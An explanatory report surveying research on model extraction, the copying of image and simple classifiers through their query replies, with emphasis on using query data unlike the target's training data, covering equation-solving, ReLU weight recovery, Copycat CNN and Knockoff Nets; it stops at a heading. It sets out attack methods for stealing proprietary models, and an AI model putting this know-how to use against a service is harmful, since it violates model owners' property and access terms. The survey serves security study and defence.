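# Model extraction with query data unlike the target's training data

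## What model extraction is and what it means for query data to be mismatched

Model extraction, or model stealing, is the copying of a machine learning model through its answers. The person copying it can send inputs and read the outputs, but cannot see the model's parameters or training data. Many commercial models are available to the public this way. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell predictions by the query and keep the model on their own servers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the usual setting for the attack. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) traces the literature back to a 2005 paper, though most of it dates from 2016 and after. It also lists substitute, surrogate, knockoff, copycat, student, stolen and clone model as names for the copy. In this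 report, the target model is the one someone wants to copy, and the copy is the model they train.

The basic attack has three steps. First, the attacker collects a surrogate dataset of inputs, which need no labels. Next, the attacker sends each input to the target and records the output. Finally, the attacker trains a new model to reproduce those outputs from the same inputs. The number of inputs sent is the query budget.

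These steps don't require the inputs to resemble the target's training data. Suppose the target sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses, and the attacker sends it a photograph of a house. None of the classes is correct, but the target still returns an answer, because a classifier of this kind has to spread its probability over the classes it has. The reply might be 70% horse, 20% dog and 10% cat. Such replies can still be useful for training a copy. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) sent a classifier of animals and vehicles only photographs of house numbers. The best copy they trained on the replies reached 66.6% accuracy over ten classes, compared with 95.5% for the target and 10% for guessing.

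The output "70% horse" is useless as a description of the house, but it gives the exact value of the target's function at one more point, and the attacker is trying to copy that function. Training makes the copy g close to the target f on inputs from the surrogate dataset, while the test compares them on the kind of inputs the target was built for. Only the distribution of inputs changes between training and testing, and f stays the same. This isn't guaranteed to work, because a copy could match the target on every house and still be wrong on every horse. Surrogate inputs are mismatched data when they come from a different distribution than the target's training data. The mismatch gap is how much worse a copy is when trained with mismatched data than with in-distribution inputs, using the same attack and query budget.

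### Accuracy and agreement

"Worse" can mean two things. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separated them. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the copy gives the true label. Agreement, which they call fidelity, is the share on which the copy gives the target's label, right or wrong. For N test inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ:

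accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[g(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

agreement = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Take ten test images, of which the target gets the first eight right and the last two wrong, and three possible copies.

| Copy | Behaviour on the ten images | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repeats the target's label every time, errors included | 80% | 100% |
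| B | Gets all ten right | 100% | 80% |
| C | Gets the last two right and the first two wrong | 80% | 60% |

A and C have the same accuracy, yet A reproduces the target perfectly and C differs from it on four images out of ten. If the target has accuracy a and the copy has accuracy b, agreement lies between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. Two models at 95% must agree on at least 90% of the test set, so when both models are good, agreement must be close to accuracy. The two measures also tend to rise and fall together in practice. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) fitted a straight line to their results in *Can't Steal?* and got an accuracy of 0.940 times the agreement.

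The measure that matters depends on the attacker's goal. A thief who wants a working classifier without paying for one cares about accuracy, so copy B would be enough. Someone who wants to study the target to attack it, for instance by finding images that fool the copy and trying them on the target, needs a copy that also reproduces the target's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues also define a stricter goal, functionally equivalent extraction, in which the copy and target give the same output on every possible input.

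Even with no mismatch, a copy's agreement with its target stays well below 100%. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker a clothing classifier's exact training images and the details of its training, and the copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of test images. Fixing the random seeds too raised this only to 93.7%. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) attributes the shortfall to randomness in the training of both models. A copy made with mismatched data should therefore be compared with one made with in-distribution data, not with 100% agreement. Agreement figures also apply only to the kind of inputs used to measure them. In the same experiment, models that agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test images agreed on only 67.1% of images altered to cause errors and 60.2% of random noise inputs.

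### What the target returns

The target's replies come in three main kinds. A classifier may return only the predicted label, such as "horse", or it may return its posteriors, the probabilities for all classes. An encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers for use in other tasks, returns that list, called an embedding. Services also offer replies with only some of the posteriors, such as the top five classes with their probabilities, and a few return logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities.

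Posteriors carry more than labels do. The label for the house drops the information that the target found it more like a dog than a cat. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, made this the basis of distillation, the training of one model to reproduce another's outputs. Their purpose was benign: a company with a large, slow model could train a small one to imitate it. Extraction is distillation without the owner's consent or data. Their example was a classifier of handwritten digits that gives one 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and gives another 2 the reverse. The difference records which 2s look like 3s. But numbers that small barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a temperature T. If the model's logits are z₁ to z_K for K classes, the probability of class i is

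qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With T = 1, the softmax gives the model's ordinary output, and a higher T flattens it. In an example from *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015), a temperature of 3 turns probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 into 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. An attacker who sees only the probabilities, not the logits, can get the same result by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1.

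The basic distillation loss for one input compares the target's softened probabilities pᵢ with the copy's softened probabilities qᵢ:

L(x) = T² · Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. (Truong and colleagues print it with a minus sign, which taken literally would reward disagreement.) Hinton and colleagues wrote the loss as a cross-entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, which differs only by a term that does not depend on the copy. The factor T² compensates for softening, which shrinks the training signal. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the copy's logit zᵢ is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. When T is large and both sets of logits average zero, this is about (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(K·T²), where vᵢ is the target's logit. At high temperature, then, training the copy amounts to matching the target's logits by squared error.

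Hinton and colleagues usually added a second term that pulled the small model towards the correct labels. Truong and colleagues left it out because surrogate inputs may, like the house, belong to none of the classes the target knows.

A further test by Hinton and colleagues shows that a model's replies can inform a copy about classes to which the input does not belong. They removed every 3 from the images used to train the small model by distillation. It then misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because it had learned to rate that class as very unlikely. After the researchers raised a single number, the model's built-in preference for answering "3", it misread only 14. When the small model was trained on only 7s and 8s and given a similar correction, its error over all ten digits was 13.2%. However, the training images were still handwritten digits, so they were much more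 like the test images than a picture of a house is like one of a horse. The researchers also chose the correction by looking at test performance, which an attacker may be unable to do.

For embeddings, the usual loss is the squared difference between the target's embedding and the copy's, summed over the surrogate dataset. To evaluate the copied encoder, researchers train a small classifier on top of each encoder for a downstream task and compute accuracy and agreement as before. Sha and colleagues found that mismatched images degraded copies made from embeddings less than copies made from labels.

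### The image datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a few public image datasets. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers, and 38 of them used a target model trained on CIFAR-10.

- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, which Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes as a labelled subset of a larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images.
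- CIFAR-100: another labelled subset of Tiny Images, with 50,000 training images in 100 classes, according to TIB's *CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100* (2024).
- STL-10: colour photographs of 96×96 pixels, also in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 100,000 unlabelled images besides; the dataset page *stl10 datset* gives ImageNet as their origin.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers): 32×32 colour photographs of digits, about 73,000 of them for training.
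- MNIST: handwritten digits in greyscale, 28×28 pixels, with 60,000 training images.
- Fashion-MNIST: greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST.
- ImageNet: about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Three ways for datasets to differ

Truong and colleagues describe a dataset by its space of possible inputs, the distribution of inputs within that space (P(X)), and the distribution of labels given an input (P(Y|X)). A surrogate dataset can differ from the target's training data in any of these three ways.

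The input spaces differ when the images have different formats. MNIST images are smaller than CIFAR-10 images and have one colour channel instead of three. A target accepts only its own format, so the attacker has to convert the images first. Truong and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits and repeated the grey values in all three channels. The converted digits are valid inputs, but they are very unlike the target's training images. The classification is not always easy to apply. For example, Truong and colleagues list SVHN as differing from CIFAR-10 in input space, although both contain 32×32 colour images.

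P(X) differs when the data have the same format but different content, as with animals and house numbers. Most people mean this kind of difference when they call query data out-of-distribution.

Truong and colleagues give class imbalance as the example of the third kind, a difference in P(Y|X). They tested it by querying an SVHN target with images of only five of the ten digits. Statisticians would usually call this a shift in P(Y), the frequency of each label, because a picture of a 3 is still labelled 3 however few the dataset contains. A true difference in P(Y|X) would mean that the same picture has different labels in the two datasets. This hardly matters in extraction, because the attacker discards any labels the surrogate images had and uses the target's replies. Leaving out five digits affects extraction by changing which images the target sees, which is a change in P(X). The effect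 in that experiment was negligible, with an accuracy of 96.1% against 96.3% for all ten digits.

So all three differences come down largely to one thing, which inputs the target receives once they are in the right format.

### What the attacker knows

Papers on extraction usually sort attacks by what the attacker has to work with. Oliynyk and colleagues use four grades:

- original data, from the same distribution as the target's training data;
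- problem-domain data, on the same subject but from another distribution;
- non-problem-domain data, which matches neither the subject nor the distribution;
- no real data, where the attacker queries the target with synthetic images only.

Mismatched data covers the second and third grades. The boundaries between grades are not always clear. If researchers train the target on half of a dataset and query it with the other half, some call the second half original data and others call it problem-domain data. Oliynyk and colleagues call it original data. A large general collection meant as unrelated data often contains some of the target's classes, and researchers either remove these classes or report the overlap. Attacks described as using no data may rely on an image generator trained on real photographs.

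A threat model states what an attacker knows, can do and wants. It includes the attacker's data, the kind of reply the target gives, whether the attacker knows the target's architecture, the number of queries allowed, and whether success means accuracy on the task or agreement with the target. Few of the 47 papers stated their threat model explicitly, so Oliynyk and colleagues had to infer most of them from the experiments. They argue that two attacks are comparable only if both assume the attacker has the same knowledge. By that standard, no group of comparable attacks contained more than 11 papers.

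An attacker who knows nothing about the target's training data may well pick a common photo dataset that resembles it, so the attacker's ignorance doesn't show that the query data is mismatched. Sha and colleagues consider an attacker with "totally no information" about the training data, and conclude that such an attacker can only use differently distributed images. They try STL-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST against targets trained on CIFAR-10. According to the class list in UCF's *CIFAR-10 & CIFAR-100*, STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, differing only in having monkeys instead of frogs. SVHN and Fashion-MNIST share none. A good copy made with STL-10 is therefore weak evidence that SVHN's house numbers would work as well.

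An attacker may know exactly what kind of images a target model was trained on but have no way to get any. Truong and colleagues think this is often true of the most valuable models, whose value comes from data that nobody else has.

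## 2016 and 2017: simple models recovered from arbitrary inputs

An attacker with no suitable data can still copy some simple models by querying them with random numbers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) for several kinds of model that cloud services offered at the time. Their attacker knew only what the service published about the training data, and wanted a copy that agreed with the target on almost all inputs.

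They measured agreement both on held-out examples distributed like the training data and on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from the whole input space.

### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is a simple classifier for two classes. It multiplies each of the d numbers in the input x by a weight, adds a bias b, and turns the sum into a probability:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Taking the log-odds of the reply undoes the last step:

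log( f(x) / (1 − f(x)) ) = w·x + b

The attacker knows x and f(x), so each query gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknown parameters, and d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them. Suppose the target has two inputs, weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5. Three queries recover it:

| Query | Reply | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
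| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. Even with replies rounded to three decimals, every recovered parameter is within 0.004 of its true value. The copy then matches the target over the whole input space, including inputs far from the three queries. The attacker can compute the weights from the replies and so does not need the training data.

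Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic regressions on six datasets, including records of income, breast cancer and diabetes, and copied each model with d + 1 random queries, where d is the number of input features. This took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies made no label errors on either test, and their probabilities differed from the targets' by less than 10⁻⁹. The income model had 108 features, so it needed 109 queries, regardless of how many people's records it was trained on.

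With more than two classes the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker fits the copy by repeatedly adjusting its parameters until its probabilities match the replies. For a five-class regression with 530 parameters, 530 queries gave 100% agreement on both tests. The researchers also copied a small neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 parameters:

| Queries | Queries per parameter | Agreement on test data | Agreement on uniform random inputs |
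|---|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 0.5 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 1 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 2 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 5 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

At the smaller budgets, the copy agreed with the target more often on real data than on random inputs, even though the attacker had queried with random inputs. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern when they copied multiclass regressions from labels alone. They suggested that real examples tend to lie far from the boundaries between classes, so a slightly wrong copy still gives them the same label as the target.

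The method also worked on a live service. The researchers trained a model to recognize handwritten digits in their own Amazon account and copied it with 650 queries for seven cents. The copy matched the original on every input they tested. A decision tree returns the same output throughout a whole region of inputs, which yields no useful equations, so for trees they instead varied one feature at a time to find where the output changed. This search could also start from a random input.

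### What the method depends on

The precision of the target's replies matters most. If the target in the example had returned only labels, the attacker would have learned only three signs (positive, positive, negative). A model with weights (0, −1) and bias 0.5 gives the same three labels but ignores the first input. Labels can still be enough if the attacker sends many more queries. For the two-class regressions, the researchers' best retraining method needed 827 label-only queries on average to match the target on over 99% of inputs. For the multiclass regressions, they used 26,000 label-only queries on average, compared with 260 when the target returned probabilities. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimals made no difference, and with two decimals the attack was still far more effective than with labels alone.

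The precision the attacker needs depends on the input. At (10, 0) the example model's log-odds are 20.5, so a service that rounds the probability to three decimals returns 1.000. The attacker learns only that the log-odds exceed about 7.6. Even if they knew that the bias was 0.5, they could conclude only that w₁ is larger than about 0.71. Amazon reported 16 significant digits, which would have been enough to recover the log-odds accurately even here, but the five decimals reported by BigML, another service in the study, would have been too few.

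The queries must also span the input space, meaning that the vectors (x, 1) for the d + 1 queries must be linearly independent. If every query has x₂ = 0, the attacker learns w₁ and b exactly but learns nothing about w₂, however many such queries it sends. The copy is then perfect when x₂ = 0 but may be very wrong otherwise. Random inputs almost always meet the condition, but a collection of real images may not. If the corner pixels are black in every surrogate image, the attacker learns nothing about the weights on those pixels. This does no harm if the corners are also black in the images the target was built for.

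The last condition is that the attacker knows the form of the model. Tramèr and colleagues tested an attack without this knowledge by copying the 530-parameter regression with a neural network of 111,005 parameters. With ten times as many queries as before, the copy agreed on 99.5% of labels instead of 100%, and its probabilities were off by about 10⁻² instead of less than 10⁻⁷. This loss of accuracy is mild, but the target was a very simple function. Oliynyk and colleagues give the same conditions for equation-solving attacks in general: the attacker must know the architecture and make one to four queries per parameter, but the inputs need not be real or meaningful.

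### Why deep networks are harder

A logistic regression applies one formula to every input, while a deep network built from ReLU units applies different formulas to different inputs. Each ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the network's logits are a linear function of the input. When a unit switches, a different linear function applies.

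A network with one input and two units shows the consequence for an attacker. Let

f(x) = u·ReLU(x) + v·ReLU(x − c)

with u = 1, v = −2 and c = 1. The function is 0 for x below 0, x between 0 and 1, and 2 − x above 1. Suppose the attacker knows the form of f but not u, v or c. Queries below 0 all return 0 and say nothing about any of the three. A query at 0.5 returns 0.5, which gives u = 1. Queries at 2 and 3 return 0 and −1, from which the attacker can work out that u + v = −1 and v·c = −2. Those are two equations in three unknowns, but with u = 1 from the query at 0.5 they give v = −2 and c = 1.

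The query at 0.5 helped determine the function above 1, because the first unit is on in both places. But queries between 0 and 1 could not have revealed v, because the second unit is off there. In general, an attacker learns about the piece a query falls in, and about other pieces only to the extent that they share parameters with that piece. Photographs of a house and a horse usually fall in different pieces of an image classifier, but they pass through the same layers and switch on some of the same units. How much a copy trained on houses learns about horses depends on that overlap, which has to be measured.

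Jagielski and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a network with a single hidden layer returns 0 on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. If each input value can take p levels, a network with 3k hidden units can be non-zero on only a fraction p⁻ᵏ of the input space. For 8-bit pixels and k = 3, that is one input in about 17 million. An attacker would need on the order of pᵏ queries to copy such a network exactly. Networks trained on real tasks are not built this way, but the proof rules out any guarantee of efficient exact extraction for every network.

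Large models also require many more queries. The 20-unit network needed five queries per parameter for its best result. At that rate, copying an image classifier that Jagielski and colleagues worked with, which has 193 million parameters, would take almost a billion queries. The fitting may also fail even when the attacker has enough replies, because training can stop at parameters that no small change improves but that still do not match the target.

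### Exact recovery of small ReLU networks

Later researchers used the linear pieces to recover the network's weights. At an input where one unit is about to switch, the slope of the network's output differs on the two sides, and the difference comes from that unit alone. By comparing slopes, an attacker can work out the unit's incoming weights up to a scale factor and a sign, then determine the sign with further queries. Jagielski and colleagues used this to recover networks with one hidden layer. Their copies of digit classifiers with up to 50,000 parameters agreed with the target on all 10,000 test images, and at 100,000 parameters they disagreed on about two. The number of queries rose from about 150,000 for the smallest network to 1.2 million for the largest. Results on CIFAR-10 matched those on MNIST for networks of the same size, so what the target had been trained to classify made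 no difference.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) extended the method to deeper networks by recovering one layer at a time. Their largest target had about 100,000 parameters but one hidden layer, and their target with three hidden layers had only 1,110 parameters. They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can send any input, and receives the complete output in 64-bit arithmetic. High precision matters because small errors in one layer make the next harder to recover.

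Later work has eased these limits, but not enough to extract ordinary image classifiers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) credits Canales-Martínez and colleagues with extracting a ReLU network of 1.2 million parameters. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports recovery from labels alone for networks with four and six hidden layers, each 16 units wide. The copies agreed with their targets on over 98% of test inputs, but those inputs were random numbers, whereas the targets were trained on images of digits and clothing. The attack also missed units that never or almost never switch on. Depth remains an obstacle. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues recovered no units in the deepest hidden layer of their largest ReLU network, even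 with access to the target's gradients and parameters. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that existing methods cannot handle the larger convolutional networks it studies, which compute in 16-bit arithmetic.

Exact recovery doesn't require queries that resemble the target's training data. However, the attacker constructs the queries one by one to find the points where units switch. A fixed collection of unrelated photographs isn't designed this way, so we can't infer from these results whether it would be enough to train a good copy.

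### Seed images for deep networks

The best-known early attack on deep networks started with images from the target's own task. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a copy of the target only to find slightly altered images that the target would misclassify. They therefore cared more about the copy's boundaries between classes than about its accuracy. They assumed the attacker saw only the labels the target returned.

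The attacker began with a small set of seed images "representative of the input domain", such as ten examples of each digit. The attacker used the target to label them, trained a first copy, and then shifted each image slightly in the direction to which the copy's output was most sensitive. The target labelled the shifted images, and the attacker trained again on the enlarged set. Six rounds turned 100 seeds into 6,400 images.

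Papernot and colleagues stressed that the seeds need not come from the target's training distribution, and they tested this on a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind. A copy built from 150 MNIST test images reached 81.20% accuracy, and one built from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad reached 67.00%. The difference looks like an early measurement of the mismatch gap, though some of it may be due to the first copy having 50% more seeds and therefore more queries. The difference was small for the researchers' own purpose, which was to make altered images that fool the target. With the same amount of alteration, 84.24% of the images made with the first copy fooled it, compared with 78.72% of those made with the second.

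The trackpad digits were still digits, and the only unrelated inputs Papernot and colleagues describe trying were random noise. Copies trained on noise failed to learn, which Papernot and colleagues thought was probably because noise does not represent the input distribution. But Tramèr and colleagues had copied their 20-unit networks using random inputs and labels alone, reaching 99.16% agreement on test data with an average of 108,200 queries per model. Noise can therefore work when the network is small and the number of queries is large. It may fail on images because a classifier gives most noise the same few labels, which would leave the copy little to learn from.

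Together, the two papers seemed to show that simple models could be copied with any inputs, while deep ones needed data resembling the task. Jagielski and colleagues still assumed in 2019 that an attacker who copies a model by training another has natural images suited to the task. But the evidence for deep networks came from images of the right subject and from pure noise. From 2018, other researchers tried natural images of unrelated subjects, which fall between the two.

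## 2018 to 2020: deep classifiers copied with unrelated images and text

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups copied deep classifiers by querying them with photographs or text that had little to do with the target's task. In most of their experiments, the attacker also had another advantage, such as millions of queries or a copy pretrained on photographs.

### Copycat CNN

In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) queried image classifiers with "natural random images", ordinary photographs chosen without regard to the target's task. Their attacker saw only the predicted labels. In a second paper, also titled *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2021) extended the work to seven tasks. They pooled two large photo collections, ImageNet and COCO, and discarded the original labels, which gave them 3,088,392 images to send to each target.

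Targets and copies were both VGG-16 networks, a standard design with 16 layers. A target often gave some labels to many more of the photographs than others, so the researchers balanced the classes before training, repeating images with rare labels and dropping some with common ones. For comparison, they trained a second copy on images from the target's own task, again with labels from the target. The table gives the accuracy of both copies as a percentage of the target's accuracy. (Accuracy here is an average over classes, so that rare classes count as much as common ones.)

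| Task | Target's accuracy | Task images sent | Copy from task images | Copy from 3.1 million unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, 101 classes | 69.2% | 101,104 | 58.3% | 96.7% |
| Handwritten digits, 10 | 99.6% | 55,000 | 94.5% | 99.6% |
| Facial expressions, 7 | 88.7% | 65,660 | 93.8% | 98.1% |
| Animals and vehicles, 9 | 95.2% | 269,100 | 94.4% | 98.4% |
| Pedestrians, 2 | 99.9% | 19,600 | 98.6% | 99.7% |
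| House numbers, 10 | 92.4% | 26,032 | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Traffic signs, 30 | 97.9% | 30,000 | 84.2% | 100.0% |

The copies made with unrelated images were nearly as accurate as their targets, though Correia-Silva and colleagues did not report agreement.

Correia-Silva and colleagues also tried 3 million images made of random pixels, but this failed. The target labelled the noise images so unevenly that some classes had no examples, and a copy can't learn a class without examples. Photographs produced enough examples of every class in all seven tasks, though the researchers note that this isn't guaranteed for other targets.

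To explain the success, the researchers plotted the target's internal features for two of the tasks. The unrelated photographs lay close to task images of the same class. But the researchers had picked these photographs by taking each task image's nearest neighbours from a pool of 200,000, so the photographs would have looked close in any case. The plot shows that some photographs land near the task images, but not how many do.

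### The unequal query budgets

The copies made with unrelated images beat those made with task images in every row of the table. Larger query budgets explain most of this advantage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using unrelated images. In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues object that the runs with unrelated data used many more queries than the runs with task data. They used 11 times as many for animals and vehicles and 158 times as many for pedestrians.

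Correia-Silva and colleagues also trained copies on smaller sets of unrelated images, down to 100,000 images. Accuracy levelled off at about 100,000 for most tasks, but only after a million for recognizing human actions. To estimate the cost of an attack that produces a copy with over 90% of the target's accuracy, they assumed 100,000 unrelated images for three tasks (digits, traffic signs, and animals and vehicles) and 500,000 for the other four.

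House numbers offer the cleanest comparison because the target's training images and the task images both came from SVHN. With 26,032 house numbers, the copy reached 98.7% of the target's accuracy. The cost estimate implies that 100,000 unrelated photographs were not enough to reach even 90%, so matching the house-number copy would take at least several times as many unrelated photographs. In most of the other tasks, the task images came from a different dataset than the target's training data, so those copies also used mismatched data, though the mismatch was milder.

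The classifier of animals and vehicles is the only case where a smaller number of unrelated images may have worked about as well as task images. A copy passed 90% with 100,000 unrelated images, compared with 94.4% for 269,100 task images. But these unrelated images were still somewhat related to the task, because the task images came from STL-10, whose pictures came from ImageNet, and ImageNet also made up much of the surrogate dataset.

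The objection shows that unrelated images are not as good as task images, query for query. It does not refute the claim in the paper's title, that random unlabelled photographs can be enough for a copy. An attacker can collect photographs of anything for free and use them against many targets, but may have to pay for each query. In the paper, a copy of a commercial service that recognizes emotions in faces needed a million queries to reach 90.3% of the service's accuracy.

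### Knockoff Nets

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) gave their attacker far fewer queries, 60,000 in the main comparison, but more informative replies, because each target returned its posteriors for all classes. The attacker knew nothing about the target's training data or what its classes stood for. In the published version, they report that the approach of Tramèr and colleagues did no better than chance on these targets.

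The four targets sorted everyday objects into 256 classes, birds into 200 species, indoor scenes into 67 types, and retina photographs into five grades of diabetic eye disease. Every target, and every copy in the main comparison, was a ResNet-34, a standard network with 34 layers. All of them were pretrained to classify ImageNet images, so they began training for their own task with useful detectors for edges, textures and shapes.

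The researchers queried the targets with images from ImageNet or from OpenImages, a collection of photographs from Flickr. They either drew the images at random or used an adaptive method that learned which kinds of image to send. For comparison, they also trained copies on the target's own training images, labelled with the target's posteriors.

| Accuracy | Objects | Birds | Scenes | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
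| Target | 78.8% | 76.5% | 74.9% | 58.1% |
| Copy, target's own images | 82.6% | 70.3% | 74.4% | 54.3% |
| Copy, ImageNet, random | 75.4% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 47.7% |
| Copy, ImageNet, adaptive | 76.2% | 69.7% | 69.9% | 44.6% |
| Copy, OpenImages, random | 73.6% | 65.6% | 69.9% | 47.0% |
| Copy, OpenImages, adaptive | 74.2% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 47.7% |
| Target's classes also in ImageNet | 42% | 1% | 15% | 0% |

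Copies made with random ImageNet images scored lower than those made with the target's own images, by 7.2 points on objects, 2.3 on birds, 7.9 on scenes and 6.6 on retinas. These figures probably understate the effect of the mismatch, because the numbers of queries again differ. The ImageNet copies used 60,000 queries, while the target's own data amounted to about 6,000 images for birds and 34,000 for retinas.

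Only two of the 200 bird species are also ImageNet classes. Orekondy and colleagues compared the target's accuracy with the copy's on classes that were and weren't in the copy's training data, and the copy scored over 70% on both groups. This is less surprising than the small overlap suggests, because the copy was trained on many images of other birds. ImageNet has a class for hummingbirds, for example, and the target's classes include three species of hummingbird, but the overlap counts only matching classes and so leaves them out.

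Retina grading is the only one of the four tasks with nothing comparable in ImageNet. The copy reached 82% of the target's accuracy, but this overstates its success because the test set had equal numbers of all five grades, so guessing would score 20%. The target was 38.1 points better than guessing and the copy 27.7 points better, which is 73% of the target's margin. The copy made from real retina photographs achieved 90% of that margin.

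In another test, the researchers added varying numbers of the target's own images to a pool of 2.2 million. Random sampling worked equally well however many they added. This is weak evidence about the value of the target's own images, because the object classifier's 23,300 training images were only about 1% of the full pool. A random draw of 60,000 would include roughly 600 of them, too few for their removal to make much difference.

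Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that describes faces, and their copies reached 76% to 82% of its accuracy. They had to query it with photographs of faces, because it returned nothing for an image without a face. A service that first checks whether an image is relevant gives an attacker no replies to unrelated images.

*Knockoff Nets* became a standard attack for researchers to test against. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses it, but sets aside a fifth of each target's dataset for the queries. A "Knockoff Nets" result in a later paper may therefore come from queries that resemble the target's training data.

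### How an image outside every class gets a graded reply

One of the ImageNet photographs that Orekondy and colleagues sent to the object classifier came back as 46% floppy disk, 18% iPod and 6% CD. Another, sent to the bird classifier, was 31% gadwall (a duck), 14% barn swallow and 12% northern flicker. ImageNet has no class for floppy disks or gadwalls. The percentages come from the last layer of the target. The earlier layers turn the image x into a list of features h(x), and the last layer computes a score for each class i from those features:

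zᵢ = wᵢ·h(x) + bᵢ

The softmax then turns the scores into posteriors. Dividing one posterior by another cancels the sum in the softmax and leaves the difference between two scores:

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h(x) + bᵢ − bⱼ

For the first photograph, log(0.46/0.18) is about 0.94, so the target scored floppy disk about 0.94 higher than iPod. It scored floppy disk about 2.04 higher than CD. Each difference gives the photograph's position along a direction in feature space that separates the two classes. A reply over 256 classes gives 255 independent measurements, even if the photograph shows none of the classes.

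A label identifies only the class with the highest score. Orekondy and colleagues measured how giving the attacker less than the full posteriors affected copies of the object classifier. Copies trained on labels alone had 76% to 84% of the accuracy they reached with all posteriors. This rose to 91% with the top two posteriors and 96% with the top five. Rounding all posteriors to two decimals lowered accuracy by only about 1%.

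A label-only attack could still work in *Copycat CNN* because, although each reply held less information than in *Knockoff Nets*, the attacker had about 50 times as many replies.

### Choosing which images to send

Random sampling wastes queries if most of the images have little to teach the copy. The adaptive method in *Knockoff Nets* used the class labels that came with the surrogate images, grouped into a tree (animals, then birds, then kinds of bird). At each level, it picked a branch z with a probability that depended on a preference score H(z):

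π(z) = exp(H(z)) / Σ exp(H(z′))

It then sent images from the chosen class to the target, computed a reward from the reply, and raised the score of a branch whose reward was above the recent average. The scores of the other branches should fall when this happens. (The paper prints the update for them with a plus sign, which would raise them as well.)

The reward combined certainty, diversity and the copy's current error on the image. Certainty was the difference between the target's two highest posteriors, on the theory that a target is most confident about images like its training data. The diversity term favored labels that had been rare in recent replies, to keep the method from settling on a single class.

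Adaptive querying worked very well when the pool contained the target's own data. The bird copy needed 10,000 adaptive queries to reach the accuracy it had reached with 60,000 random ones. When the pool was only ImageNet or OpenImages, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 4.5 points, except for the retina classifier with ImageNet, where it fell by 3.1. Orekondy and colleagues say the target gave confident predictions for every image, so certainty was a poor guide. The fall may also be chance, since three points is within the usual sampling error for the retina test set of 1,000 images.

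For the bird classifier, adaptive selection learned to send mostly images of birds and other animals, so part of its benefit came from making the queries more like the target's training data. Random selection is therefore the better test of whether unrelated images work. Adaptive selection shows what an attacker gains by searching a general collection for more relevant images.

In *ActiveThief*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) used active learning to select queries, meaning that a model helps choose its own training examples. Their attacker sent the target a first batch from a public dataset, trained a copy, used the copy to choose the next batch, and repeated. One of their rules chose the inputs the copy was least certain about, whereas the certainty reward in *Knockoff Nets* favoured inputs the target was most certain about. They applied the method to text and image classifiers, and found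 that a selected fraction of the public data was enough to make useful copies.

### Random words

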